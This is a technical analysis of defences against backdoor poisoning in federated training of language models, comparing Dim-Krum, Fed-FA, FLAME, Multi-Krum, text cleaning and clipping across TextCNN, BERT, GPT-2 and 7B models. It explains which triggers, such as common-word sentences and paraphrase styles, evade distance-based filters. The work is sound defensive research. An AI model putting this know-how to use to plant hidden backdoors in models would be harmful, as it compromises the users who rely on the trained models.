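In a single coordinate (one model parameter), honest clients' updates scatter around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A malicious client's update scatters the same way, but the backdoor shifts it by $\Delta$. Zhang, Su and Sun call the ratio $|\Delta|/\sigma$ the relative backdoor strength. A shift of 0.01 stands out if honest clients typically differ by 0.001, but not if they differ by 0.1.

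Suppose a filter receives one honest and one malicious update and treats whichever lies farther from $\mu$ as malicious. It makes a mistake when the honest one lies farther out. If the scatter is Gaussian, the probability of a mistake is

$$P_{\text{error}}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. To see why, write the honest update as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_1$ and the malicious one as $\mu+\Delta+\sigma\varepsilon_2$. The filter errs when $(\Delta/\sigma+\varepsilon_2)^2<\varepsilon_1^2$, which is the same as

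$$\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1\right)\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_1\right)<0 .$$

The two factors are independent normal variables with mean $\Delta/\sigma$ and variance 2, and their product is negative when exactly one of them is.

The filter errs about 14% of the time at a relative backdoor strength of 2 and about 49% of the time at 0.2, which is barely better than chance. The error never exceeds 50%, however weak the backdoor.

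Real filters add up squared distances over a whole set $A$ of coordinates. The malicious update's total exceeds the honest one's by $m_A=\sum_{i\in A}\Delta_i^2$ on average, with a variance of $v_A=4\sum_{i\in A}(\sigma_i^4+\sigma_i^2\Delta_i^2)$ if the coordinates are independent. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

$$P_{\text{error}}^{(A)}<\frac{v_A}{m_A^2}.$$

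Suppose a model has a million coordinates, all with $\sigma=1$, and a backdoor shifts 100 of them by 3. Over all coordinates, the error bound is $4(1{,}000{,}000+900)/900^2$, or about 4.9, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Over only the 100 shifted coordinates, it is $4\cdot100\cdot10/900^2$, or about 0.005. A normal approximation estimates the error rate at about 33% over the million coordinates and practically zero over the 100.

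By the same calculation, a backdoor that changes few of the $d$ coordinates produces an average gap of about $\sum\Delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2\sqrt d)$ standard deviations. If the model grows a hundredfold, the sum of squared shifts must be ten times as large for the backdoor to stay equally visible.

### Finding the shifted coordinates

The server has no information about which 100 coordinates were shifted. The difference between two honest updates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so in this example two honest clients differ by more than 3 in about 3.4% of coordinates. These 34,000 coordinates look at least as suspicious as a typical shifted one.

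Dim-Krum compares each pair of clients only on the 0.1% of coordinates where they differ most. In the example, the thousand largest differences between two honest clients are all above about 4.65. A coordinate that the backdoor shifts by 3 has a 12% chance of exceeding that, so only about 12 of the 100 shifted coordinates would be selected. If the shift were 6, more than 80 would be. Selecting the largest differences therefore helps if the backdoor changes a few parameters by a large amount, but does little if the changes are moderate.

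The theory also favours coordinates with a high $|\Delta|/\sigma$, whereas Dim-Krum selects those with a high $|\Delta|$, as if every coordinate had the same spread $\sigma$. Zhang, Su and Sun chose $|\Delta|$ because estimates of $\sigma$ are numerically unstable and malicious clients could manipulate them. But spreads vary widely in a text model. Honest clients barely change the embedding row of a rare token, so even a small shift there has a high $|\Delta|/\sigma$, and Dim-Krum may miss it because other coordinates have larger differences.

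### Images against text

Zhang, Su and Sun argue that text backdoors have a lower relative strength than image backdoors and are therefore harder to filter out. Part of their evidence compares results from different papers. They write that with one malicious client in ten, image backdoors succeed less than 75% of the time even under plain averaging, whereas text backdoors easily exceed 95% under most defences. The image figure comes from *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021), which used two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, and gave its clients uneven data. The text experiments used other attacks and evenly distributed data. Wan and Chen also ran a text task, but they tested it only against swapped labels and reversed updates, so it provides no evidence about text backdoors.

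Zhang, Su and Sun trained LeNet on handwritten digits and TextCNN, a small convolutional network for text, on four classification datasets. For both, they measured the relative backdoor strength and the ratio of the malicious client's Krum score to the median client's score. Over all coordinates, both measures were higher for images, and the score ratio was far above 1 for images but below 1 for text. When they kept only the coordinates with the largest shifts, the ratio for text also rose above 1.

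Both networks are convolutional, so Transformers don't explain this difference. The data may not be the only cause either. TextCNN has 7.5 million weights in its word embeddings alone, while LeNet has roughly 60,000 in total, and the same shift is harder to detect among more coordinates. The image figures also average three attacks, including label flipping, which relabels ordinary images and probably changes an update more than a hidden trigger does.

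*Fed-FA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast between images and text. On handwritten digits, two malicious clients in ten gave an attack success rate of 39% under plain averaging, and three gave 95%. Krum and the coordinate-wise median kept the rate near 10%, roughly the share of any one digit in the test set, even with four malicious clients. On text, a single malicious client defeated both defences on average.

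### Malicious updates that look more ordinary than honest ones

A score ratio below 1 means that the malicious client looked more ordinary than the median client. Low relative strength can't explain this, because in the theory a shift only adds to the expected distance. Even the weakest backdoor would make a malicious client indistinguishable from the others, not closer to the centre. The theory assumes that malicious updates scatter as widely as honest ones, and that assumption evidently failed. One possible reason is that a fixed trigger is easy to learn. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples produce only small gradients, which would make the malicious update shorter. Zhang, Su and Sun do not test this explanation.

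Distance-based filters can do much worse than chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ranked ten clients from most to least suspicious, with up to four of them malicious. Random ranking would give malicious clients an average rank of 5.5, but Multi-Krum gave them 8.43, close to the least suspicious end. It discarded four clients and caught 1.7% of the malicious ones, whereas discarding four at random would catch about 40%. A stricter threshold would not help in such a case, since it would mostly remove more honest clients.

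When several clients plant the same backdoor, their updates may also resemble each other. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with about 7 billion parameters, whose clients trained LoRA adapters, and found that the malicious updates agreed with each other more than the honest ones did. In one set of tests, FLAME caught 16% of the malicious clients and discarded half of the honest ones. But if the *Dim-Krum* experiment used that paper's usual single malicious client, resemblance between attackers cannot explain its low score ratio.

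### The Dim-Krum algorithm

Dim-Krum keeps the framework of Multi-Krum and changes how it measures distance. In each round the server does the following.

1. For each pair of clients $i$ and $j$, it finds the set $T_{ij}$ of the $K=\lfloor\rho d\rfloor$ coordinates where their updates differ most, with $\rho=10^{-3}$, and averages those differences:

$$d_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{l\in T_{ij}}\left|x_l^{(i)}-x_l^{(j)}\right|$$

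2. It gives each client a score, the sum of its distances to its nearest neighbours. With ten clients these are the five nearest others.
3. It adds 0.9 times the client's score from the previous round, which already includes earlier rounds. A client that is slightly unusual every time thus builds up a high score.
4. It finds the client with the lowest score and averages the updates of that client and its five neighbours. It discards the other four.
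5. In every round but the last, it adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate. The standard deviation is $\lambda$ times the spread of the retained updates in that coordinate, with $\lambda=5$.

The third step works only if the same clients keep returning. In these experiments, all ten clients took part in every round. A keyboard app that samples a few phones from millions each round would rarely have a previous score to add.

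The noise can hide a change that only one retained client makes. Suppose one of the six shifts a coordinate by $\Delta$ and the other five leave it alone. Averaging reduces the shift to $\Delta/6$. The spread among the six is about $0.37\Delta$, so the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.9\Delta$, eleven times the remaining shift. This applies to the row of a rare trigger word, but also to the row of a harmless word that only one honest client uses.

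### Results on small text models

Zhang, Su and Sun tested four attacks on TextCNN, with one malicious client in ten and evenly distributed data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over datasets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), Amazon reviews and news articles. The Krum column stands for a family of methods that includes Krum and Multi-Krum.

| Attack | Trigger | Plain averaging | Median | Krum | Dim-Krum |
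|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | Rare word; only its vector changes | 99.4 | 80.7 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| BadWord | Rare word | 99.2 | 87.8 | 64.2 | 15.3 |
| BadSent | "I watched this 3d movie" | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 22.2 |
| HiddenKiller | Sentence structure | 78.8 | 60.1 | 41.6 | 22.9 |

Krum's effectiveness depends heavily on the type of trigger. It stops an attack that changes only one word's vector, but has almost no effect when the trigger is a sentence made of common words. Dim-Krum reduces the average attack success rate across all four attacks to 18%, compared with 94% under plain averaging and 54% under Krum. It also lowers main-task accuracy by about two percentage points.

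Ordinary classification errors account for some of that 18%. In a two-class task, a model with 89% accuracy assigns about 11% of inputs to the wrong class, with or without a trigger. On Amazon reviews, Dim-Krum had a main-task accuracy of 88.6% and an attack success rate of 11.4%, so the backdoor was probably gone. On SST-2, the accuracy was 78.1% and the attack success rate was 32.7%, about ten points more than ordinary errors would produce.

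The averages also combine very different runs. Zhang, Su and Sun report that the attack success rate is low when Dim-Krum identifies the malicious client and high when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percentage points. Anyone deploying the method should therefore look at how often it fails as well as the average.

The method needs all of its parts. Against BadSent, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 53% without the memory and to 64% without the noise. The rate reached 99.9% when the method measured distances over all coordinates, even with the memory and noise. The method worked about equally well with a thousandth, a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of the coordinates, but the attack success rate rose to 48% with a hundredth.

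More realistic conditions weakened the defence. The average attack success rate was 24% with two malicious clients, 36% with three and 54% with four. With one malicious client but unevenly distributed data, it was 57%, and main-task accuracy fell to 78%, compared with 85% under plain averaging. The theory predicts this trend, since uneven data increase $\sigma$ and so lower the relative backdoor strength. Real clients nearly always have uneven data, so 57% is a more useful figure than 18% for most deployments.

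Zhang, Su and Sun also tested attackers who kept their updates close to honest ones. The attack success rate stayed between 13% and 18%, but these tests used only rare-word triggers, not the sentence trigger, which was the hardest to filter out.

Besides TextCNN, the experiments covered a bidirectional LSTM and a bidirectional GRU, but no Transformer. The attack success rate averaged about 23% for both the LSTM and the GRU. The paper lists Krum's result against EP on the LSTM as 53.69%, which is also the overall average for TextCNN, but the LSTM average printed below it implies about 12%.

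### Fed-FA: weighting coordinates by their importance

Fed-FA keeps all the coordinates but gives them different weights. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between one client's value for parameter $k$ and the average over all clients. The client's score is

$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{d}H_k\,\delta_k^2$$

where $H_k$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameter $k$. It measures how sharply the loss rises when that parameter moves away from its best value. With all weights equal to 1, the score would be the ordinary squared distance from the average.

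Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive this formula from the data. If $p$ is the distribution of all clients' data together and $q$ that of one client, they show that, to leading order,

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)\ \ge\ \frac{f''(1)}{2}\sum_{k}H_k\,\delta_k^2 .$$

$D_f$ is an f-divergence, a general measure of how much two distributions differ. The score estimates the smallest difference in data that could account for the client's parameters. A small change in a sensitive parameter can require a greater difference in data than a large change in an insensitive one. The derivation assumes that every client trains to its own optimum, that the differences between clients are small and that parameters do not interact in the loss.

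The server has no access to client data, so it has to estimate the weights indirectly:

1. It takes a few unlabelled texts, four per class, and labels them at random.
2. It runs them through the global model and uses the average squared gradient of each parameter as an estimate of $H_k$.
3. It corrects the weights in the word table. So few texts leave out most words, including any rare trigger. The server keeps the total weight of the table but redistributes it in proportion to the square of each coordinate's average change across clients.
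4. It scores all clients and averages the six with the lowest scores out of ten.

Using correct labels instead of random ones made almost no difference. Removing the correction for the word table mattered more, raising the attack success rate from 20% to 40%. The rate was 59% with the ordinary squared distance, and 42% when the weights were redistributed over the entire model instead of the word table. Anyone adapting the method to a model without a word table, such as a speech Transformer, will have to replace the word-table correction.

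The main experiments used a GRU, an LSTM and TextCNN, with the same four attacks and datasets as before. Fed-FA had an average attack success rate of 19.5%, compared with 31.6% for Dim-Krum and 60% for Multi-Krum, and its main-task accuracy was slightly higher than that of plain averaging. In the ranking test it caught two thirds of the malicious clients and wrongly discarded about a third of the honest ones. Discarding honest clients did little harm here because their data were similar. With uneven data, main-task accuracy fell to 79% and the attack success rate was 52%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because an honest client with unusual data also differs from the rest.

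Results from the two papers are not interchangeable, although the set-ups are nearly the same. Against the median, EP succeeded 81% of the time in *Dim-Krum* but 13% of the time in *Fed-FA*. *Dim-Krum* trained for 30 rounds and *Fed-FA* for 10, which may or may not explain the difference. The lower figure agrees better with Yoo and Kwak's finding that the median protects rare rows. *Fed-FA* also ran the Dim-Krum defence with less noise than its designers used for TextCNN, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

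### A different ranking on BERT

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran a small test on BERT, the only Transformer in either paper, using SST-2 and two of the attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Rare word (BadWord) | Sentence (BadSent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| Median | 79.3 | 92.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.9 | 37.4 |
| Dim-Krum | 48.4 | 46.0 |
| Fed-FA | 9.1 | 27.1 |

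Fed-FA still performs best, but Multi-Krum now does better than Dim-Krum, which was designed to fix its weaknesses. Multi-Krum almost completely stops the backdoor when the trigger is a rare word. *FedSecurity* (2023) likewise reports that Multi-Krum brought BERT's accuracy close to its attack-free level when one client in ten was malicious.

BERT starts from pretrained weights, so honest clients may make small and similar updates. That would lower $\sigma$ and raise the relative backdoor strength, and a whole-model distance could then detect the backdoor. This is a guess, because neither paper measured relative backdoor strength on BERT. Dim-Krum's settings may also be wrong for BERT. A thousandth of the coordinates is about 8,500 in TextCNN but about 110,000 in BERT-base, and nobody has shown that the same fraction suits both.

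The two papers thoroughly document that distance-based filters fail on text in small convolutional and recurrent networks. Results from one dataset and two attacks are not conclusive, but they show that this failure does not automatically extend to a pretrained Transformer. Before choosing a filter, a defender can check this by planting a test backdoor from one simulated client and dividing that client's score by the median score. If the ratio is well above 1, ordinary Multi-Krum may be enough for that kind of trigger.

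### Cleaning the text before training

A backdoor that hardly shows in the parameters can be obvious in the training text. A trigger word like "cf" is rare in English but must occur often in poisoned data for the model to learn it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this difference by having each client clean its own text in three stages before training.

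The first stage scores every text with the Flesch Reading Ease formula and removes those that score far below the client's average, for example by more than two standard deviations:

$$\text{FRE}=206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The second stage looks for unusually frequent words, ignoring common ones such as articles, and alters the texts that contain them, mostly by substituting synonyms. The third looks for unusually frequent word sequences and removes the texts that contain the most of them, up to a tenth of the data.

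Chen and Li tested this cleaning method on five classification datasets with ten clients, four of which took part in each round. Cleaning cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from at least 91% to between 5% and 26%, and that of inserted-sentence triggers from at least 96% to between 5% and 42%. Main-task accuracy never dropped by much more than one percentage point. The method was much weaker against text rewritten in a biblical style, where the attack still succeeded 40% to 52% of the time. It works by counting repeated words and phrases, and a rewritten text need not repeat any particular one.

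It is unclear why the readability stage works. Chen and Li explain that triggers make text harder to read, but the formula gives higher scores, meaning easier text, when words are short. Adding "cf" to a ten-word sentence with 15 syllables raises its score from about 70 to 73, if "cf" counts as one syllable. Yet on one set of reviews, this stage alone reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers from 91% to 8.5%. Combining stages also made some results worse. On SST-2, the frequency stage alone cut a rare-word trigger's success rate to 12%, but with the readability stage added, the rate was 47%. Anyone adopting the method should test each stage separately on their own data.

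The cleaning happens on the client, so it works with secure aggregation, unlike Dim-Krum and Fed-FA, which need to see individual updates. In principle, it also doesn't depend on the model's architecture, although Chen and Li do not name the network they trained. The drawback is that a malicious client can skip the cleaning. Chen and Li describe their attackers as malicious, but the poisoned clients in their experiments run the defence as instructed, so the results apply only to poisoned clients that still follow the protocol.

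## Running existing defences unchanged on BERT and GPT-2

The BERT test in *Fed-FA* covered only one dataset and two triggers. Kim and colleagues ran a broader comparison, applying four existing defences to two Transformers with almost no adaptation. Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped every rare-word trigger in these tests, but neither stopped a trigger made of whole sentences.

### The experiment

Kim and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Malicious clients made up 10% of the clients in one set of runs and 20% in another, and were active from round 10 to round 30. If the server drew clients at random, each of those rounds would have had an average of one malicious client at 10% and two at 20%, and about a third of them would have had none at 10%.

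The first model, BERT, was trained to classify SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative, and was tested against three attacks. BadNet inserts a fixed trigger such as "cf" into some training texts and changes their labels. RIPPLe also uses a fixed trigger, but trains the model so that the backdoor and the main task interfere less. BGMAttack uses a large language model to paraphrase texts, and BERT learns to treat the style of the paraphrase as the trigger.

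The second model was GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and was trained to predict the next token in Shakespeare's works. The attacks on it were a variant of BadNet and two versions of Neurotoxin, which confines a backdoor to weights that honest clients rarely change. One version used rare tokens as the trigger, and the other used sentences containing profanity and hate speech.

### Results by defence and trigger

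The table shows attack success rates. The figures for norm clipping and weak differential privacy on GPT-2 come from the runs with 10% malicious clients.

| Model and trigger | Norm clipping | Weak differential privacy | Multi-Krum and FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fixed trigger (BadNet) | 50% as soon as the attack began | 100% almost at once | Below 10% |
| BERT, fixed trigger (RIPPLe) | Above 90% after round 15 | 100% almost at once | Below 10% |
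| BERT, paraphrase (BGMAttack) | 61% on average | 61% on average | Below 50% |
| GPT-2, rare token (BadNet, Neurotoxin) | 94% within 12 rounds | 90% within 17 rounds | 0% |
| GPT-2, sentence (Neurotoxin) | 68.4% within 10 rounds | – | About 70% in under 10 rounds |

The perturbation defences largely failed on both models. With 20% malicious clients they did even worse, and on GPT-2 every successful attack passed 90% in fewer than five rounds. Kim and colleagues do not mention the screening defences weakening in this way.

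On BERT, weak differential privacy did worse than clipping alone. This may be because Kim and colleagues describe the method as adding noise to the global model, with no clipping step, whereas the version Sun and colleagues proposed clips first and then adds noise. Kim and colleagues also don't state the clipping limit or the amount of noise, so a stricter setting might have done better.

The paraphrase result may understate how well BGMAttack worked. Kim and colleagues count the attack as successful only if its rate stays above 50%, because random guessing between two classes would give 50%. But a trained classifier does not guess at random. If all the triggered test texts come from the class that the attacker wants to flip, a clean model (one without a backdoor) gives the attacker's answer only when it misclassifies a text. The BadNet rates below 10% suggest that the test was set up this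 way, since a clean model would score about 50% on an even mixture of both classes. A rate of 40% for BGMAttack could then mean that the backdoor worked on many of the texts. Checking this would require running the same paraphrased texts through a clean model.

On GPT-2, the sentence trigger became about as strong under screening as under norm clipping, and about as quickly. The later stages of FLAME did not help either. FLAME clips updates to the median length, which hardly affects a malicious update of ordinary length. With $\lambda=0.001$, the noise is about 19 times as long as the clipping limit, but it is spread over 355 million parameters. Its standard deviation in any single direction is a thousandth of the limit, so it barely disturbs a backdoor that depends on a few directions.

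Kim and colleagues do not report main-task performance for any of these runs, so it is unclear whether screening reduced it by discarding useful updates. Multi-Krum did so in Yoo and Kwak's experiments, lowering DistilBERT's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

### Why a sentence trigger can look honest

Both versions of Neurotoxin ran on the same model against the same defences, so the difference between 0% and 70% probably comes from the trigger. Kim and colleagues suggest that updates trained on profane sentences may not differ much from those from honest clients. They did not measure the distances between updates, but there are good reasons to expect the two kinds to be similar.

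Honest clients hardly change a rare token's embedding row, so a large change there adds in full to the malicious client's distance from every other client. A trigger sentence made of common words relies on embedding rows and hidden units that honest clients change in every round, so its relative backdoor strength is low.

A backdoor that makes the model complete a sentence with a plausible word may also need a smaller change to the model's output than one that targets an arbitrary word. To raise a word's probability to 70%, the attacker must increase its log-odds by about 3 if the probability starts at 10%, but by about 15 if it starts at one in a million.

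Next-token prediction also helps disguise the attack, because every client trains the model to continue its own texts, and a malicious client does the same with sentences of its choice. An honest client whose users often write abusive sentences could send a very similar update. In sentiment classification, by contrast, the attacker has to attach wrong labels to texts, which conflicts with honest clients' updates. This may be one reason Multi-Krum held a sentence trigger to 37% on BERT in *Fed-FA*, although that trigger was a harmless remark about a film.

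A defender can test this explanation with little extra work by recording which clients the filter discards in each round of a simulation. If the filter keeps malicious clients about as often as honest ones, the malicious updates do resemble honest ones by its criteria. If it discards malicious clients nearly every time and the model still learns the backdoor, the few malicious updates that get through must be enough.

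### The cost of comparing clients

For GPT-2 Medium, aggregation took 3.9 seconds with a perturbation defence, 27.03 seconds with a screening defence, apparently Multi-Krum, and 63.20 seconds with FLAME. Kim and colleagues expect this overhead to "grow exponentially" for models with billions of parameters, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. With $m$ clients in a round and $d$ parameters, the time is roughly

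$$T\approx a\,m\,d+b\,\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,d$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the hardware and software. The first term covers the averaging and the second the comparison of every pair of clients. The time is therefore linear in the number of parameters and quadratic in the number of clients.

A model with 7 billion parameters is about 20 times as large as GPT-2 Medium, so at the same speed, screening would take about nine minutes with Multi-Krum and 21 minutes with FLAME. Screening time grows faster with the number of clients than with model size. Ten clients form 45 pairs and 100 clients form 4,950, so Multi-Krum could take up to 50 minutes on GPT-2 Medium with 100 clients per round.

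Memory may become a problem sooner than computing time. At four bytes per parameter, ten updates take up 14 gigabytes for GPT-2 Medium and 280 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. But squared distances and dot products are sums over parameters, so the server can load one layer at a time and add that layer's contribution to each pair's total. This gives the same results as comparing whole updates.

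The measured times also depend heavily on the implementation. Chen and colleagues timed FedGraph, their pairwise defence, with 50 clients and LoRA adapters of about 17 million parameters. This involves 1,225 pairs and about 21 billion comparisons of single parameters, more than the 16 billion for ten clients with GPT-2 Medium. Their server needed about 0.75 seconds, including the clustering. Faster code or hardware may therefore be able to greatly reduce the 27 seconds that Kim and colleagues measured.

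On DistilBERT, Yoo and Kwak found that their experiment took 1.8 times as long with Multi-Krum as with plain averaging. Research on small image models would not have revealed this slowdown. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.35 seconds for plain averaging and 0.44 seconds for Krum on handwritten characters, using the small convolutional network LeNet.

Since FLAME takes more than twice as long as Multi-Krum, Kim and colleagues propose, but do not test, a faster alternative that combines Multi-Krum with light clipping or noise. It would probably not stop sentence triggers, which got past both kinds of defence when they were used separately.

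### Why Krum-type filters failed in *Dim-Krum*

Comparing the results trigger by trigger removes most of the apparent contradiction between these results and those of Zhang, Su and Sun, who found that Krum-type filters fail on text. The table gives attack success rates under Krum-type filters in the *Dim-Krum* column, and under Multi-Krum and FLAME in the other two.

| | *Dim-Krum* | Kim and colleagues, BERT | Kim and colleagues, GPT-2 |
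|---|---|---|---|
| Model | TextCNN, a small convolutional network | Transformer encoder | Transformer decoder |
| Malicious clients per round | Exactly 1 of 10 | 1 or 2 of 10 on average | 1 or 2 of 10 on average |
| Rare word | 64% | Below 10% | 0% |
| Sentence | 97% | – | About 70% |
| Rewritten text | 42% (syntax) | Below 50% (paraphrase) | – |

The two studies' results conflict only for rare words. The filters failed against sentence triggers in both studies. For rewritten text, the numbers are compatible, but the two teams judge them by different standards. Zhang, Su and Sun regard 42% as a weak defence, but it would count as a success under a 50% threshold.

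The number of malicious clients is unlikely to explain this disagreement. In *Dim-Krum*, the average attack success rate under Krum-type filters did rise from 54% with one malicious client to 74% with two and 96% with four. But Kim and colleagues report successful screening in one experiment even with about two malicious clients per round. Some of those rounds may have had no malicious clients, though, and the attack lasted about 20 rounds instead of 30, which gave the attackers fewer chances.

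The model is a more likely explanation. In *Fed-FA*, Multi-Krum held a rare-word trigger to 13% on BERT but did badly on small networks. In two studies, then, rare-word triggers were easier to filter out on BERT. Pretraining may be the reason, if it keeps honest updates small and similar, but BERT also differs from TextCNN in architecture and size. Training BERT from random weights under the same attack would help separate these causes, but none of these studies did so.

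The length of local training may also contribute. In *Dim-Krum*, each client trained on 10,000 examples per round. If Kim and colleagues divided the 67,000 training texts of SST-2 evenly among 100 clients, each client had only about 670. Longer training lets honest clients' updates drift further apart, which makes a backdoor harder to detect. Nobody has varied the length of local training while keeping the model and trigger fixed.

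Which weights the attacker changes also matters. On TextCNN, Krum-type filters worked far better against a rare-word trigger when the attacker changed only that word's embedding. Kim and colleagues don't report how much of the malicious update fell on the trigger's embedding. Finally, the *Dim-Krum* figures average Krum, Multi-Krum and the related filter Bulyan, so the result for Multi-Krum alone may have been better or worse.

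### Tests on other Transformers

FLAME performed much worse in the closest test from 2026. Chen and colleagues ran it on LLaMA2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with clients training LoRA adapters. Four of the ten clients were malicious in every round. One attack used the made-up word "BadMagic" to trigger insulting answers. On LLaMA, the attack success rate was 71% under plain averaging and 77% with FLAME. FLAME lowered the rate from 52% to 48% on Qwen and from 32% to 22% on Mistral. In the LLaMA test, it discarded 7.5% of the malicious updates and 61% of the honest ones.

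The rare-token result on GPT-2 therefore does not extend to every Transformer, but several conditions changed at once, including the number of malicious clients. With ten clients, FLAME searches for a group of at least six similar models. If four clients are malicious, only six honest ones remain, so one honest client with unusual data is enough to prevent an all-honest group of that size. If two are malicious, eight honest ones remain, and an all-honest group of six can still form without two of them.

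Chen and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients, but only for plain averaging and FedGraph. With one malicious client, the "BadMagic" attack succeeded just 13% of the time on LLaMA without any defence. They did not test Multi-Krum. Their measurements of main-task performance are also hard to trust. The undefended model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of about 256,000. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would have given a lower perplexity for any of the three models, so either the models or the measurement was probably faulty.

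Studies that report that FLAME failed may have tested different versions of it. Nguyen and colleagues complain that one team claimed to have bypassed FLAME after implementing only the clustering, without the clipping and noise. Kim and colleagues included all three stages, but with the slightly different formulas described earlier.

Dao and colleagues compared many defences under the same conditions, but only on images. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed pattern as the trigger, Multi-Krum caught 83% of the malicious updates and FLAME caught 11.5%, though Multi-Krum had the advantage of being given the number of malicious clients in each round. On handwritten characters, Multi-Krum caught 26% and FLAME 69%. The ranking of the two defences can therefore change with the dataset and network, even among image classifiers.

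In their benchmark, Dao and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, to classify the sentiment of tweets. The attack success rate of a sentence trigger rose above 95% and stayed there for 200 rounds after the attack ended. They report this attack only against plain averaging, although the setup would have been a good test of whether screening can stop a sentence trigger on a Transformer classifier with naturally uneven data.

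## Setting clipping and noise layer by layer

Kim and colleagues applied clipping and weak noise to BERT and GPT-2, treating each model as a whole, and found that they did little against backdoors. Researchers at Apple found that giving each layer its own clipping limit helps a large speech Transformer learn despite privacy noise. Per-layer limits might also weaken backdoors, but nobody appears to have published a direct test.

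### How clipping and weak noise became the default

Clipping and noise were first used in federated learning to protect privacy. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues clipped every client's update and added enough noise to the average to hide whether any one person had taken part. In 2019, Sun and colleagues adapted the procedure to defend against backdoors.

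In Sun and colleagues' test on handwritten characters, a clipping limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and allowed an attacker to shift the average by about 0.1. A limit of 5, which failed without noise, allowed a shift of about 0.17. Honest clients could also hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, and training on these would counteract the backdoor. Hardly any honest client trains against a rare trigger word. This difference may be why Sun and colleagues' backdoor became less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, while Yoo and Kwak needed only 0.1% on film reviews.

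Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might do better by designing the most harmful update within the limit, and they left open how model size affects the result. Clipping and weak noise still became common baselines, partly for convenience. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang and colleagues used them in most experiments because other defences were harder to reproduce. A paper that reports beating existing defences may therefore have beaten only these two.

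### Update sizes differ widely between layers

The layers of a Transformer often change by different amounts, so a single clipping limit may not suit them all. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) reports large differences in gradient size between the parameters of pretrained Transformers, and finds that the position of layer normalisation influences these differences. BERT normalises after each attention or feed-forward step and GPT-2 normalises before it, so limits tuned on one may not suit the other.

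Some convolutional networks have a similar imbalance. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that the embedding layer, which first turns the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the other layers in both Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network.

In the Apple study, *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) measured client updates layer by layer in a 36-block Transformer. Updates to layer normalisation had norms about ten times as large as those of attention updates, although layer normalisation has far fewer parameters. Some early blocks also changed more than later ones. The smallest attention updates had a norm of around $10^{-6}$, compared with an average of 0.7 for a whole update.

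The imbalance depended on the starting model and the data. Layer normalisation dominated when Pelikan and colleagues started from a model pretrained on other English recordings, but not when they trained the same kind of network centrally from random weights on English, or when they fine-tuned French and German models. A defender therefore has to measure the layers of the actual model, in a simulation with honest clients, rather than copy limits from another project.

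### A separate limit for each layer

Per-layer clipping applies the norm-clipping rule to each layer's part of the update separately. Each layer $h$ has its own limit $C_h$, and these limits together make up the total limit $C$:

$$C^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}C_h^2$$

The whole update then stays within $C$, so the same amount of noise gives the same privacy guarantee as global clipping. Pelikan and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the total among $H$ layers, where layer $h$ has $d_h$ parameters:

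$$C_h=\frac{C}{\sqrt H}\ \text{ (uniform)},\qquad C_h=C\sqrt{\frac{d_h}{\sum_i d_i}}\ \text{ (dimension-based)}$$

(One passage of the paper omits the square root in the second formula, which would make the limits too small.)

For a model with four layers and $C=4$, the uniform budget gives each layer a limit of $4/\sqrt4=2$. The table lists the norm of each layer's update.

| Update | Before clipping | Global clipping | Per-layer clipping |
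|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (8, 1, 1, 1) | (3.9, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| Malicious, in one layer | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Malicious, spread evenly | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |

The honest update has a total norm of $\sqrt{67}$, or about 8.2, mostly because of one large layer. Global clipping multiplies the whole update by 0.49, which roughly halves the contribution of the other three layers too. The update concentrated in the second layer has a total norm of exactly 4, so global clipping leaves it unchanged and about eight times as long as the clipped honest update in that layer. With per-layer clipping, it is only twice as long. Both kinds of clipping leave the evenly spread update unchanged.

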